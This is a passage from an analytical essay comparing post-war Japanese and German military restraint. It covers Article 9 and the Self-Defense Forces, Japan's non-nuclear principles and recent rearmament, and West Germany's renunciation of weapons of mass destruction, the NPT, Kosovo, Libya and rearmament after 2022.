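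In June 1946 Shigeru Yoshida, who had succeeded Shidehara, told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the article in effect ruled out even defensive war, and that most recent wars had begun in the name of self-defence. That summer a Diet committee under Hitoshi Ashida added a phrase that tied the ban on armed forces to "the aim of the preceding paragraph". Ashida later said this allowed forces that only defended Japan, since the preceding paragraph concerns international disputes. The committee's minutes, which the Diet published in 1995, don't record him saying so at the time. The Allied commission supervising the occupation noticed the loophole and insisted on a clause requiring ministers to be civilians, which would matter only if Japan could have soldiers.

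Who wrote the constitution still matters politically, because conservatives have long complained that foreigners imposed it. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a convention of her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in April 2026 that the party sought a revision initiated by the Japanese people themselves. The LDP has wanted to revise the constitution since 1955 and has governed Japan for all but a few years since then.

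### From police reserve to Self-Defense Forces

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, MacArthur needed the American garrison in Japan for the war and ordered the Japanese government to raise a "police reserve" of 75,000 men. The reserve became the National Safety Force in 1952 and the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) in 1954, and none of the three names contained the word "army".

The government argued that the SDF was compatible with Article 9 because every state keeps a right to defend itself, and forces no larger than self-defence requires are not "war potential". Higher courts did not overturn that interpretation. In 1959 the Supreme Court accepted that Japan had a right of self-defence, but did not decide whether its forces were lawful. A district court declared the SDF unconstitutional in 1973, but a higher court set the ruling aside three years later.

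The argument that made the SDF lawful also limited what it could do. If Japan could have only the minimum it needed for its own defence, it couldn't acquire weapons suited only to attack or fight for an ally when Japan itself was not under attack. In June 1954 the Diet's upper house also resolved that the SDF would not go overseas. The government had set aside much of the plain meaning of Article 9's second paragraph, but it continued to defend its policy as an application of the article. Many of its members thought the article was invalid, but the government didn't claim this.

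Politicians also limited the new force's political influence. Berger writes that civilian officials monitored its officers, while other ministries effectively controlled the departments that handled its money and procurement. Conscription was never on the political agenda. The old Imperial Army had been a mass organization with strong support in society, and Japan's leaders did not want its successor to become one too.

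### The crisis of 1960 and the settlement after it

Nobusuke Kishi, prime minister from 1957, hoped to revise the constitution and make the alliance with the United States more equal. The treaty of 1951 gave the United States bases in Japan without clearly obliging it to defend the country. Kishi's new treaty, signed in January 1960, added that obligation. Its terms were better for Japan, but many people feared that the bases would draw Japan into American wars. They also distrusted Kishi, who had been a minister in the wartime cabinet and had signed the declaration of war on the United States.

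On 19 May police carried protesting Socialist members out of the Diet, and the LDP approved the treaty in their absence. Huge crowds surrounded the building over the following weeks. A student died in a clash with police, and the government had to ask President Eisenhower to cancel his visit. The treaty took effect in June, and Kishi resigned.

His party nevertheless won the election that November. His successor, Hayato Ikeda, promised to double incomes within ten years and left the constitution alone. Miyashita dates Japan's settled policy from then: a low military profile, reliance on the United States and a focus on economic growth. The left's alternative of unarmed neutrality, which meant ending the alliance and abolishing the SDF, also lost support. In polls Berger cites, the share of Japanese who preferred alignment with the United States rose from 44 per cent in 1960 to 49 per cent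 in 1978, while the share who preferred neutrality fell from 32 to 25 per cent.

Yoshida had already supplied the language for this settlement by calling Japan a "merchant nation". Berger explains that the phrase combined the left's ideal of a "peace nation" with the pursuit of profit, which conservative voters could support. The idea of a merchant nation does not strictly rule out sending troops abroad, but governments had justified the ban on doing so as part of Japan's new identity, so lifting it would have looked like a change of national character. Later cabinets added a ban on arms exports, three principles against nuclear weapons and a ceiling on defence spending of one per cent of national product.

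### What the opinion polls show

Miyashita's polls show that more Japanese people at first supported rearmament than opposed it, and that opponents outnumbered supporters only after the SDF existed. In the early 1950s more people also wanted to revise the constitution than to preserve it. Support for revision then fell but later recovered, and in April 2003 the *Yomiuri* newspaper found 54 per cent in favour. In the same poll, 67 per cent wanted Japan to play a more active part in international security.

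Part of the early change in poll answers may reflect a change in what the question meant. In 1951, when people were asked "Should Japan rearm?", the country had almost no forces of its own. By 1956 it already had an army in all but name, and someone content with that army could reasonably answer "no". The polls on constitutional revision have a similar weakness, since in the early 1950s it was much less clear that Japan could have an army without revising the constitution.

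The question about nuclear weapons changed less in meaning. Most Japanese opposed acquiring them throughout, but the share in favour fell by more than half between 1955 and 1981. This is good evidence that antimilitarism grew, at least towards the most destructive weapons. The 1955 result also shows that a mass movement can coexist with a sizeable dissenting minority. By early that year, about 32 million of Japan's roughly 88 million people had signed a petition to ban nuclear weapons, after fallout from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat.

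By the 1970s, few Japanese had much faith in armed force to keep them safe. Berger reports a 1972 *Yomiuri* survey in which only 6 per cent called military power a very effective means of defending the nation, while 32 per cent said this of economic instruments such as trade and aid. However, the respondents lived under American protection and may have been judging what Japan's own forces could add to it.

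### Why the restraint lasted

Berger argues that the restraint is cultural. Defeat discredited the army, and the political battles of the 1950s produced compromises that later generations of politicians took for granted. This account predicts slow change and a fight over each step. Berger points to Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda's attempt in 1978 to pass laws for a military emergency, which met too much resistance to pass as planned. In 1987 many foreign policy experts wanted to send minesweepers to the Persian Gulf, but opponents within the LDP prevented it. Berger says that if a government made a major change that violated the existing norms, and no demonstrations, political confrontations or changes of government followed, this would show that culture was not driving policy.

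Miyashita accepts that the norm existed but thinks it rested on American protection and prosperity, so the public should become less pacifist whenever danger grows or that protection looks doubtful. Besides the polls, Miyashita cites two parties as evidence. The Socialists had campaigned for unarmed neutrality for decades, but in 1994 their leader, Tomiichi Murayama, became prime minister in a coalition with the LDP, declared the SDF constitutional and called the American alliance indispensable. Miyashita concludes that the further the Socialists were from power, the more pacifist they could be. Kōmeitō, a party with Buddhist backing and a pacifist past, also moved away from pacifism after it joined the LDP in government, and its votes allowed the government to send the SDF to the Indian Ocean and Iraq.

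This is persuasive about politicians, but less so about their voters. The Socialists won 70 lower-house seats in 1993 and 15 in 1996, after giving up their main principle. Some pacifist supporters may have left in disgust, but the party had also split and the electoral system had changed, so the result is hard to interpret.

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, questions whether there was much restraint to explain. In *Pacifism or Passing the Buck?* (2004) she argues that Japan had become one of the world's foremost military powers despite its antimilitarist norms. "Passing the buck" means leaving a costly job to someone else, and a country that does this will build up its forces when the threat grows or its protector does less. Miyashita agrees that Japan was not weak, but replies that Lind measures total spending, and that Japan spent much less than one would expect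 for the size of its economy. Both measurements are right. Total spending indicates what Japan could do in a war, while the share of income is a better guide to how hard it was trying.

Izumikawa (2010), in *Explaining Japanese Antimilitarism*, argues that neither culture nor power alone explains Japanese antimilitarism, and divides it into three parts: pacifism; "antitraditionalism", the fear that nationalists who want a stronger army also want to restore the pre-war order; and fear of entrapment, the worry that an ally will drag Japan into its own wars. All three were present in 1960, when Kishi's past, the American bases and the memory of the war all contributed to opposition to the revised US-Japan security treaty. On Izumikawa's account, resistance to a proposal should depend on how many of the three it arouses. A United Nations peacekeeping mission, for example, should meet less resistance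 than joining an American war under a nationalist prime minister.

In the inequality pS + C ≥ G, Berger's explanation concerns C, the internal penalty for breaking the rule. Lind and Miyashita emphasize how Japan's alliance and circumstances keep G, the gain from breaking it, small. Fear of entrapment also lowers G, because the United States may ask for Japan's forces more often as they become more capable. Some of what looked like moral objection to a larger army may therefore have been prudence, so Izumikawa's three-part division is useful even to someone who doubts that the parts can be measured separately.

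### Peacekeeping, allies and missiles

Japan paid about $13 billion towards the coalition's costs in the 1991 Gulf War but sent no troops, and many Japanese leaders felt humiliated by how little thanks it received. In June 1992 the Diet passed a law allowing the SDF to join United Nations peacekeeping. Socialist members walked slowly to the ballot box to delay the vote and offered to resign their seats. The law required a ceasefire and the consent of the warring parties, and allowed soldiers to use weapons only to protect life. About 600 army engineers then went to Cambodia to repair roads and bridges. Berger reports that the public cautiously came to support such missions after the first ones had begun. Japanese troops later worked in Iraq under similar restrictions, supplying water and rebuilding roads while other countries' soldiers guarded them.

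The next change was to the ban on collective self-defence, meaning the use of force to help another country under attack. Governments had held since 1972 that Article 9 did not allow it. On 1 July 2014 Shinzō Abe's cabinet reinterpreted the article to let Japan fight if an attack on a close partner threatened Japan's own survival, if no other means would do, and if it used the minimum force necessary. In June 2015 three constitutional scholars, including one the LDP itself had invited, told a Diet committee that the bills to implement this were unconstitutional. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated outside the Diet that August. The bills passed in September, and the LDP won the next two national elections.

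The scope of the new condition became clearer in November 2025, when Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan, including a naval blockade, could threaten Japan's survival. China responded by curbing tourism to Japan, halting imports of Japanese seafood and restricting exports of rare-earth minerals (Gaens, 2026, *Japan's security policy under Prime Minister Takaichi*). In a Nikkei newspaper poll, 55 per cent of Japanese nevertheless thought her statement appropriate.

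Abe's reinterpretation left Japan's arsenal much as it was. The change came in December 2022, when Fumio Kishida's government adopted three new security documents, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine and four months after Chinese missiles landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone. The documents set a course towards defence spending of 2 per cent of GDP, about twice the old level, and provided for "counterstrike" weapons that could hit an attacker's territory. Albessard (2026) explains in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* that Japan may use these weapons only after an attack has occurred, and that pre-emptive strikes remain forbidden. By March 2026 Japan had deployed the first long-range missiles at Kumamoto and modified a destroyer to fire American Tomahawks. It had not settled when in a war it would use them, or how it would coordinate them with American forces.

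There was far less protest in 2022 than in 2015, and much of the argument was about the taxes needed to pay for the buildup. Public opinion had moved along with policy. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, finds that voters broadly support the buildup because of growing threats from abroad.

Arms exports are different. In April 2026 the government lifted its long-standing ban on exporting lethal weapons, and now allows sales to partner countries that have signed the necessary agreements, generally excluding those at war. Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026) reports a June and July poll by Kyodo News and its member papers, in which 53 per cent favoured keeping the ban or reconsidering the policy. Another 36 per cent would have limited exports to non-lethal equipment, even for allies, so at most 11 per cent endorsed the change.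 Yet people can disapprove of a change without caring enough to punish the government for it, and Sakaiya notes that Takaichi's cabinet has kept relatively high approval ratings since it took office.

### The three non-nuclear principles

In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō declared that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into its territory. Albessard traces these principles partly to years of protest, including protests against visits by American ships suspected of carrying nuclear weapons. But Satō had already asked President Lyndon Johnson in January 1965 to confirm that the United States would defend Japan with its nuclear weapons, and told him he could not say so publicly at home. In January 1968 Satō presented the three principles and reliance on American nuclear protection as parts of a single policy. The Diet adopted the principles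 as national policy in 1971, but Liberal Democratic Party governments have always refused to make them law.

The ban on introducing nuclear weapons was the weakest of the three from the start. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Okinawa, which it still governed, until 1972. In 2010 a government panel confirmed that Japan had also tacitly let American ships call at its ports without asking whether they carried nuclear weapons. That year Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told the Diet that in an emergency the government of the day would have to decide whether to admit nuclear-armed vessels. Takaichi's cabinet has reaffirmed this position.

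Officials have considered several times whether Japan should build nuclear weapons, most notably in studies of 1968, 1970 and 1995. Each study concluded that the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits. Japan would put its alliance at risk, face sanctions and isolation, and be especially vulnerable while building the weapons. Albessard takes this as evidence that policymakers made a deliberate choice rather than being held back by an aversion. It also fits Hurd's description of self-interested compliance, in which officials keep checking whether following a rule still serves their interests. The public seems to hold the rule more as a conviction. If so, a cabinet that came to favor building the weapons would still have to answer to voters who object on principle.

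That conviction is hard to measure from polls taken since 2025. Late that year, a Nikkei newspaper poll found that 46 per cent wanted to keep the three principles and 39 per cent wanted to revise the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. The Kyodo poll of mid-2026 found that 76 per cent wanted to uphold the principles. The gap probably reflects the questions rather than a sudden change in opinion, because Nikkei offered a specific, limited revision as the alternative, while Kyodo asked about the principles as a whole. Polls on nuclear sharing, under which Japan would host American nuclear weapons and have a say in their use, show a similar gap. In 2023, 47 per cent supported a public debate about it. In the 2026 poll, 77 per cent thought Japan should not pursue it, according to Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*.

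Takaichi wrote in 2024 that the ban on introducing nuclear weapons into Japan was not realistic, and in November 2025 she declined to confirm that all three non-nuclear principles would survive a revision of the 2022 security documents. But in August 2026 she told a reporter in Nagasaki that the government still upheld the three principles as a fundamental policy (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press*). She would not discuss the wording of the new documents, which the government aimed to complete by the end of 2026.

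### A two-thirds majority and no amendment

An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members in each house of the Diet and then a majority in a national referendum. The LDP alone won more than two-thirds of the lower house on 8 February 2026, taking 316 of the 465 seats, according to CSIS's *Takaichi Dominates Japan's Lower House Election*. Its partner, the Japan Innovation Party (JIP), won another 36. But the coalition lacks even a simple majority in the upper house, and Jiji Press reported in *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (2026) that attempts to reach agreement with the opposition had made little progress.

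The two governing parties also disagree about how to amend Article 9. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the LDP would keep both paragraphs as they are and add a new article mentioning the SDF, while the JIP would delete the second paragraph and establish a national defence force in its place. Takaichi wants a proposal "in sight" by her party's convention in February 2027. The Diet has made more progress on a different amendment, which would give the cabinet emergency powers, but the LDP has not set up a drafting committee even for that one.

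The JIP's proposal challenges the norm more directly than the LDP's because it would remove the ban on war potential altogether. LDP politicians can argue that their proposal only describes what already exists, but critics doubt this. In Xinhua's *Representatives from across Japanese society call for safeguarding pacifist constitution* (2026), the emeritus professor Ryūichi Ozawa objects that naming the SDF in the constitution could change its legal status and powers. Supporters of amendment respond, in Gaens's summary, that the gap between the constitution's text and Japan's actual forces weakens respect for law, and that civilians cannot properly control a military the constitution does not recognize.

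The share of Japanese who support an amendment in polls depends heavily on the question, and sometimes on who is asked. Jiji Press' *Majority Hope Constitutional Revision Debate to Advance* (2026) reports that 51.4 per cent of respondents in February expected progress in the Diet's deliberations, but people can expect progress without wanting the constitution changed. The same month The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that 81.1 per cent of Japanese respondents in a Kyodo survey supported or tended to support adding the SDF to Article 9. But Kyodo had approached 465 people, exactly the number of seats in the lower house, three days after the election, so the respondents were probably the new members rather than a sample of the public. Politicians seem keener on amendment than voters. Seo (2026), in *Sanae Takaichi tops favorability among House of Representatives candidates*, reports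 that 55 per cent of candidates in that election supported constitutional revision, while Sakaiya finds that voters who back the defence buildup do not share the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending.

In the *Yomiuri*'s annual poll in 2024, more than 60 per cent of respondents favoured revising the constitution in general. About three-quarters saw no need to change the first paragraph of Article 9, which renounces war, but just over half thought the second paragraph, on armed forces, needed changing. Many respondents evidently want to keep the promise not to wage war and change the rest of the article to reflect the forces Japan already has. A referendum on the LDP's wording might therefore go differently from one on the JIP's.

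Opponents of amendment still hold large protests, though smaller than they once were. About 14,000 people rallied outside the Diet on 3 November 2026, the eightieth anniversary of the constitution's promulgation. The text has survived partly because of people like them and partly because of the two-thirds rule. No amendment has ever reached a referendum, so nobody knows which has mattered more.

### Berger's forecast

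In 1996 Berger expected Japanese policy to change very slowly unless Japan suffered a major shock, such as an attack on its cities or the loss of its US alliance amid new threats. Neither has happened. The forecast fit events well for almost twenty years, as Japan sent troops to build roads under rules that kept them out of combat.

Berger's forecast has done worse since 2014. In twelve years Japan has claimed a right to fight for its partners, acquired missiles that can reach its neighbours, set out to double the share of national income it spends on defence and opened its arms industry to foreign buyers. Berger had cited Japan's lack of aerial refuelling aircraft and helicopter carriers as evidence that it avoided offensive weapons, but it has since acquired both. The forecast made an exception for a major shock, but it could hardly fail if any alarming event abroad, such as the invasion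 of Ukraine, counted as one. Japan's policy more likely changed because smaller shocks added up. China and North Korea expanded their arsenals, and after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 the Japanese had new reasons to doubt American promises. Miyashita's account, in which attitudes follow the sense of danger, predicts this change better than Berger's does.

Berger's own test of his theory gives more mixed results. The changes of 1992 and 2015 met the resistance he expected. The buildup of 2022 met little, but public attitudes had also shifted, and his theory allows policy and belief to change together. The lifting of the arms export ban is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the government acted against the stated views of most people and lost little by it. Opposition could still grow once Japanese weapons are used in another country's war.

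The forecast has held on fighting abroad. By late 2026, more than a decade after claiming the right of collective self-defence, Japan had not used it. Miyashita's theory can explain why Japan armed itself when it did, but it less easily explains why Japan loosened its limits on weapons so much more than its limits on using them. This difference could have arisen because the Japanese internalized the renunciation of war more deeply than the ban on armed forces, or because Japan's ally still does most of the fighting. A war over Taiwan would test Japan's restraint far more than the Gulf War did, because it would take place close to Japan's islands and probably involve American forces based there.

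## Germany's renunciation of weapons of mass destruction and its reluctance to use force

West Germany's renunciation of weapons of mass destruction grew stricter over time, whereas Japan started with a sweeping constitutional ban that later governments narrowed. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's 1954 promise left large gaps, and later governments closed most of them through treaties ratified in 1975 and 1990. Germany still has no nuclear weapons of its own, though it could probably build them within a few years. Its reluctance to use force has changed more. Germany sent aircraft to fight in the Kosovo war in 1999, and it has been rearming on a large scale since 2022.

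### What Adenauer promised

On 3 October 1954, while the Western allies were negotiating West Germany's entry into NATO, Adenauer declared in London that the Federal Republic would not manufacture atomic, chemical or biological weapons "in its territory" (*Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty*, 1954, German History in Documents and Images). Three weeks later, the seven members of the Western European Union, a defence pact that West Germany was joining, wrote the promise into a protocol and agreed that the pact's own inspectors would check it.

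West Germany also gave up the weapons on a second list, which covered long-range and guided missiles, some naval mines, larger warships and strategic bombers. But the pact's council could amend this list by a two-thirds majority if the West German government requested a change and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. The protocol contained no such procedure for atomic, chemical and biological weapons.

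Adenauer's pledge covered only manufacture "in its territory", so it did not rule out buying nuclear weapons, owning them or helping another country to make them. The protocol's definition of an atomic weapon also excluded anything used for civilian purposes or research, so West Germany could build reactors and learn to enrich uranium. The other members kept their right to make all these weapons, although the council could limit the stocks they held on the European mainland.

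According to Hansard (1954), Britain's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that nobody had asked Adenauer for the declaration and that it was "a voluntary act". *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) calls the declaration a precondition for joining NATO and rearming. Both can be right, because the French parliament had rejected an earlier scheme for German rearmament in August 1954, and Adenauer could see without being asked what would reassure it. In Hurd's terms this was self-interest, because Adenauer gained an army, an alliance and the end of the occupation.

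Rombach (2025) writes in *No, Germany is not getting the Bomb. Why should it?* that Adenauer regarded the promise as a temporary measure until Germany had fully recovered its standing. In 1961 Adenauer told President Kennedy that it was legally valid only as long as circumstances stayed the same, and that the former American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had agreed. A State Department study the following year could not confirm that Dulles had said so.

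### The secret talks with France and Italy

Circumstances began to change within two years of the promise. In 1955 a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war in central Europe with more than five million West German casualties. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by about a third. Adenauer protested to Washington and wrote that autumn that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. In October he made Franz Josef Strauß, until then the minister for atomic affairs, his minister of defence.

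France soon offered a way around the dependence on Washington. Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, describes a secret French proposal to develop and produce nuclear warheads jointly. The plan was compatible with the 1954 declaration as long as production took place outside Germany. Italy joined the talks, and in April 1958 the three defence ministers agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France. Charles de Gaulle returned to power that June and ended the project almost at once, because he wanted a French bomb under French control.

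The talks are poor evidence for a German taboo, because the cabinet discussed nuclear weapons as something it might acquire and a French president stopped the project. This is so even if Krieger is right, as may well be the case, in thinking that West Germany never aimed at an independent arsenal and could at most have had nuclear forces with its allies' consent. Strauß was also not acting alone. Schwarz (1989), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, uses the chancellor's appointment diaries and records of his conversations to argue that Adenauer followed nuclear policy closely and tried to make the main decisions himself.

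The public was more reluctant than Adenauer. In April 1957 he told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery. A month later he told his party's executive that 67 per cent of West Germans opposed giving such weapons to their army. Schwarz reports that he feared the issue would ruin the election campaign, but in September he won an absolute majority. The following spring parliament voted to equip the army with launchers for American warheads, despite large protests by a movement called Kampf dem Atomtod ("fight against atomic death").

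Similarly, in 1983 Helmut Kohl supported the deployment of new American missiles that most voters disliked, and his party won 48.8 per cent of the vote. Many Germans sincerely opposed nuclear weapons, but too few changed their vote over the issue to make a chancellor fear losing an election.

### A shared fleet and a treaty few in Bonn wanted

American officials worried that a later chancellor would want more than launchers. In the early 1960s they proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of some 25 ships carrying American nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. West Germany would help pay for the fleet and have some say in its use, but the United States would keep a veto. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose of the fleet was to make it harder for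 the Germans to press for their own weapons. A Soviet diplomat responded to this kind of reasoning by saying that contact with the weapons would give West Germany "the nuclear disease".

West Germany was almost the only NATO member enthusiastic about the proposed fleet. Britain wanted to keep its own nuclear deterrent, de Gaulle objected to anything that tied Europe more closely to Washington, and the Soviet Union would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed the fleet. President Johnson let the plan lapse in 1965. West Germany instead received a seat on NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where members without nuclear weapons could discuss strategy but not decide it.

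The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, closed most of the gaps in Adenauer's promise. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to make them anywhere or accept them, or control over them, from anyone. Strauß, by then finance minister, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. In *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, he vowed to fight the NPT as a matter of conscience, first inside the government and then in public. An American diplomat found that none of the 50 or 60 leading politicians and officials in Bonn supported the NPT, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*.

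Few of these opponents wanted to build a bomb. They feared that the treaty would make West Germany permanently inferior to Britain and France, that Soviet inspectors would spy on its nuclear industry, and that Moscow would use the treaty to interfere in NATO. An American analysis published by the National Security Archive found that, beneath these fears, Germans did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently while the Soviet Union still refused to let their country reunite, because they could use that option as a bargaining chip.

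West Germany could realistically have built nuclear weapons. A 1966 American intelligence estimate, cited by the National Security Archive, concluded that the country could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years.

The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats could not agree, and Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger put off the decision until after the election of September 1969. The Social Democrat Willy Brandt then formed a government without the Christian Democrats and signed the treaty on 28 November. Parliament approved it in 1974, and West Germany completed ratification in 1975.

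### Coercion, prudence or conviction

An ally's promise of protection reduces G, the gain from having the forbidden weapon, but Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that the promise is not enough. A threatened country can never be certain that its protector will stay, so it will want both the protection and the bomb. To stop it, the protector must also threaten to leave. The United States therefore had to raise S, the penalty, by including its own departure in it. The threat works only on a country that depends heavily on its protector, and only if the protector also promises to stay if the country complies.

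Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this persuasive, partly because it explains, as reassurance cannot, why 12 of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War still explored or pursued nuclear weapons. West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, so it had as much reason as any ally to feel safe. But Miller asks why a country would start seeking nuclear weapons if it could foresee the threat, and suggests that the United States had not yet earned a reputation for punishing allies that did so.

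There is some direct evidence of American threats. In September 1962 Kennedy said that if Germany began a weapons programme, the United States might have to "haul out". But he said this to a British minister, so the remark shows what he was willing to do without showing that the Germans had heard the threat. In February 1968 Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, was blunter with Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat. He told Barzel that if West Germany refused to sign the NPT and armed itself, it would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed.

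The timing of Rostow's warning counts against the coercion argument. Ten months earlier, Kiesinger had told the American vice-president that he disagreed with conservatives who thought the treaty politically unacceptable, according to the Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 11806 to State Department, 'Vice President's Visit III'* (1967). Barzel left the warning out of his report to Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the treaty, and Brandt signed it after the Nixon administration had eased the pressure. American threats were not especially effective on other matters either. When Washington linked troop levels to West German purchases of American arms in the mid-1960s, Bonn still fell far behind on its payments.

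It is also unclear how much of a West German nuclear weapons effort there was to stop. American intelligence reported in June 1963 that it had no indication of West German plans for an independent nuclear force. Badalassi and Gloriant, in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, think that American scholars have inherited the alarm of American officials. They introduce two historians' explanations of West German restraint. Andreas Lutsch emphasizes the prudence of West German leaders, who understood how dangerous it would be to seek nuclear weapons without American approval. Benedikt Schoenborn points to Brandt's belief that the Nazi past gave Germany a particular duty to work for peace, and that this required it to renounce nuclear weapons openly.

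Prudence and coercion are hard to separate here. A government that expects punishment can comply without being threatened, so the record may lack threats only because everyone understood the consequences. Even Brandt, whose convictions are well documented, argued that West Germany would have no friends if it stayed outside the treaty. In a July 1968 letter to Kiesinger, he argued for signing on the grounds that West Germany's policy of détente would otherwise lose credibility.

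Fear of American and Soviet reactions therefore seems the best explanation for why no West German government tried to build a bomb in the 1960s. Leaders' convictions explain more about who signed the treaty and when. Brandt and Kiesinger faced much the same international pressures, yet Kiesinger delayed and Brandt signed. But Brandt was also free of coalition partners who had threatened to bring down the government over the treaty, so his beliefs don't fully explain the difference.

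### The price of reunification

In 1990 the two German states signed the Two Plus Four Treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. It allowed Germany to reunite, which opponents of the NPT had wanted to hold out for. In Article 3 the two German states confirmed that they would not make, own or control any nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and declared that the united Germany would keep to this. The same article limited the German armed forces to 370,000 people.

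The renunciation in the 1990 treaty went well beyond Adenauer's. It covered possession and control as well as manufacture, and it had no territorial limit. The treaty also has no withdrawal clause, whereas the NPT lets a country withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

The renunciation still allowed American nuclear weapons on German soil, except in the former East Germany, where the treaty banned them. About 20 American bombs are stored at Büchel air base in the west of the country. In a war, German pilots could drop them, but only if the American president released them. Germans have argued about these bombs for decades, and successive governments have kept them. Whatever taboo Germany has against a German bomb has never extended to relying on another country's bombs.

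### Maull's civilian power

In a 1990 essay, the political scientist Hanns Maull called Germany and Japan the new "civilian powers". By his definition, a civilian power accepts that it has to work with others to reach its goals. It relies mainly on economic and other non-military means, keeps armed force in reserve to protect those means, and is willing to hand authority to international institutions. Such a state may fight, but one would expect it to do so as a last resort, alongside allies and with a basis in international law.

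The idea was plausible in 1990, when the Federal Republic had never sent soldiers into combat abroad. It became harder to apply when its allies' positions conflicted with international law.

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from driving out Kosovo's Albanian population. The United Nations Security Council had not authorized the bombing, because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution. Germany sent fourteen Tornado aircraft, some of which fired missiles at Serbian radars. This was the first German combat mission since 1945, and it was ordered by a government of Social Democrats and Greens, the two parties with the closest ties to the peace movement.

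The foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, defended the war before a Green party conference in May. He said he had learned two lessons from German history, "never again war" and "never again Auschwitz", and that in Kosovo the second had to come first. One protester hit him with a bag of paint, which damaged his eardrum. The delegates then rejected a demand for an immediate and permanent end to the bombing. This was a dispute about application, in the terms used earlier, because both sides accepted that Nazi crimes imposed duties on Germany but disagreed about what those duties required.

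Germany had other reasons to take part. It had sheltered more than 300,000 refugees from the war in Bosnia and did not want another wave. The new government also had to convince its allies that it was reliable. Maull concluded in 2000 that Germany was still a civilian power, because it had acted with its partners and had worked hard for a diplomatic settlement. This is a fair reading, but if a war without a United Nations mandate is compatible with civilian power, the concept is very flexible and its requirement of a legal basis does little to limit the use of force.

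Germany had fought alongside its allies in 1999 without a Security Council mandate, but in 2011 it stayed out of the war in Libya, which had both a mandate and the support of Germany's closest allies. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, and on 17 March 2011 the council authorized force to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour. Germany, which then had a temporary seat on the council, abstained together with Russia, China, India and Brazil. It also withdrew its ships from NATO's operations in the Mediterranean.

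A civilian power might have good reasons to abstain. The German foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, doubted that air strikes on Libya would be enough and feared a long war, and the country's later collapse made his doubts look more reasonable than they had at the time. But breaking with its allies did Germany more harm than it had expected, and the government offered to send crews for surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan to make up for it. Polls taken that month found that most Germans approved of the intervention, but that most did not want German forces to join it.

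Those polls are probably a better guide to German behaviour than Maull's definition. Many Germans accepted that force was sometimes justified but preferred other countries to use it. Their governments followed this preference unless refusing to fight would badly damage the alliance, as they thought it would in 1999. Gerhard Schröder, the chancellor who had sent aircraft to Kosovo, refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when France also refused and Germany was therefore not alone.

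### Rearmament after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed German defence policy within days. On 27 February 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of 100 billion euros for the armed forces and promised to spend more than 2 per cent of national income on defence. The day before, his government had dropped its objections to sending weapons to Ukraine, although Germany had long tried to keep its arms out of active wars. In March 2025 parliament changed the constitution so that most defence spending no longer counts towards the legal limit on borrowing. Germany is also stationing a brigade of about 5,000 people in Lithuania, its first permanent deployment abroad since the Second World War.

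Germany has certainly moved away from the preference for non-military means, Maull's second criterion for a civilian power, but a large army is not a break with its whole post-war history. In the 1980s West Germany had conscription, almost half a million soldiers and a defence budget of around 3 per cent of national income. The small, underfunded army of 2022 was mostly a product of the quiet years after the Cold War. Germany now plans to have 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, well below the ceiling set in 1990.

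The comparison suggests that Germans, unlike many Japanese, never internalized a rule against having a strong army. The rule they had accepted since the 1950s was that the army should serve an alliance and defend its territory, and rearmament since 2022 stays within that rule. Scholz repeatedly refused to give Ukraine long-range Taurus missiles for fear that Germany would be drawn into the war, and no German government has sent troops to fight there.

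By contrast, Germany abandoned its policy against sending weapons to countries at war in a single weekend and with little resistance, even though the policy had been a point of principle for the governing Greens and Social Democrats in particular. Many of the government's supporters felt that German history demanded helping the victim of an invasion, much as Fischer had argued in 1999.

### The nuclear debate of 2025 and 2026

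Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 reopened Germany's debate about nuclear weapons, as the Russian invasion had reopened the debate about its army. That March, President Emmanuel Macron renewed an offer, which Germany had largely ignored in 2020, to discuss how French nuclear weapons could help protect the rest of Europe. The French and German governments began formal talks in August, according to *Germany and nuclear deterrence*, an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

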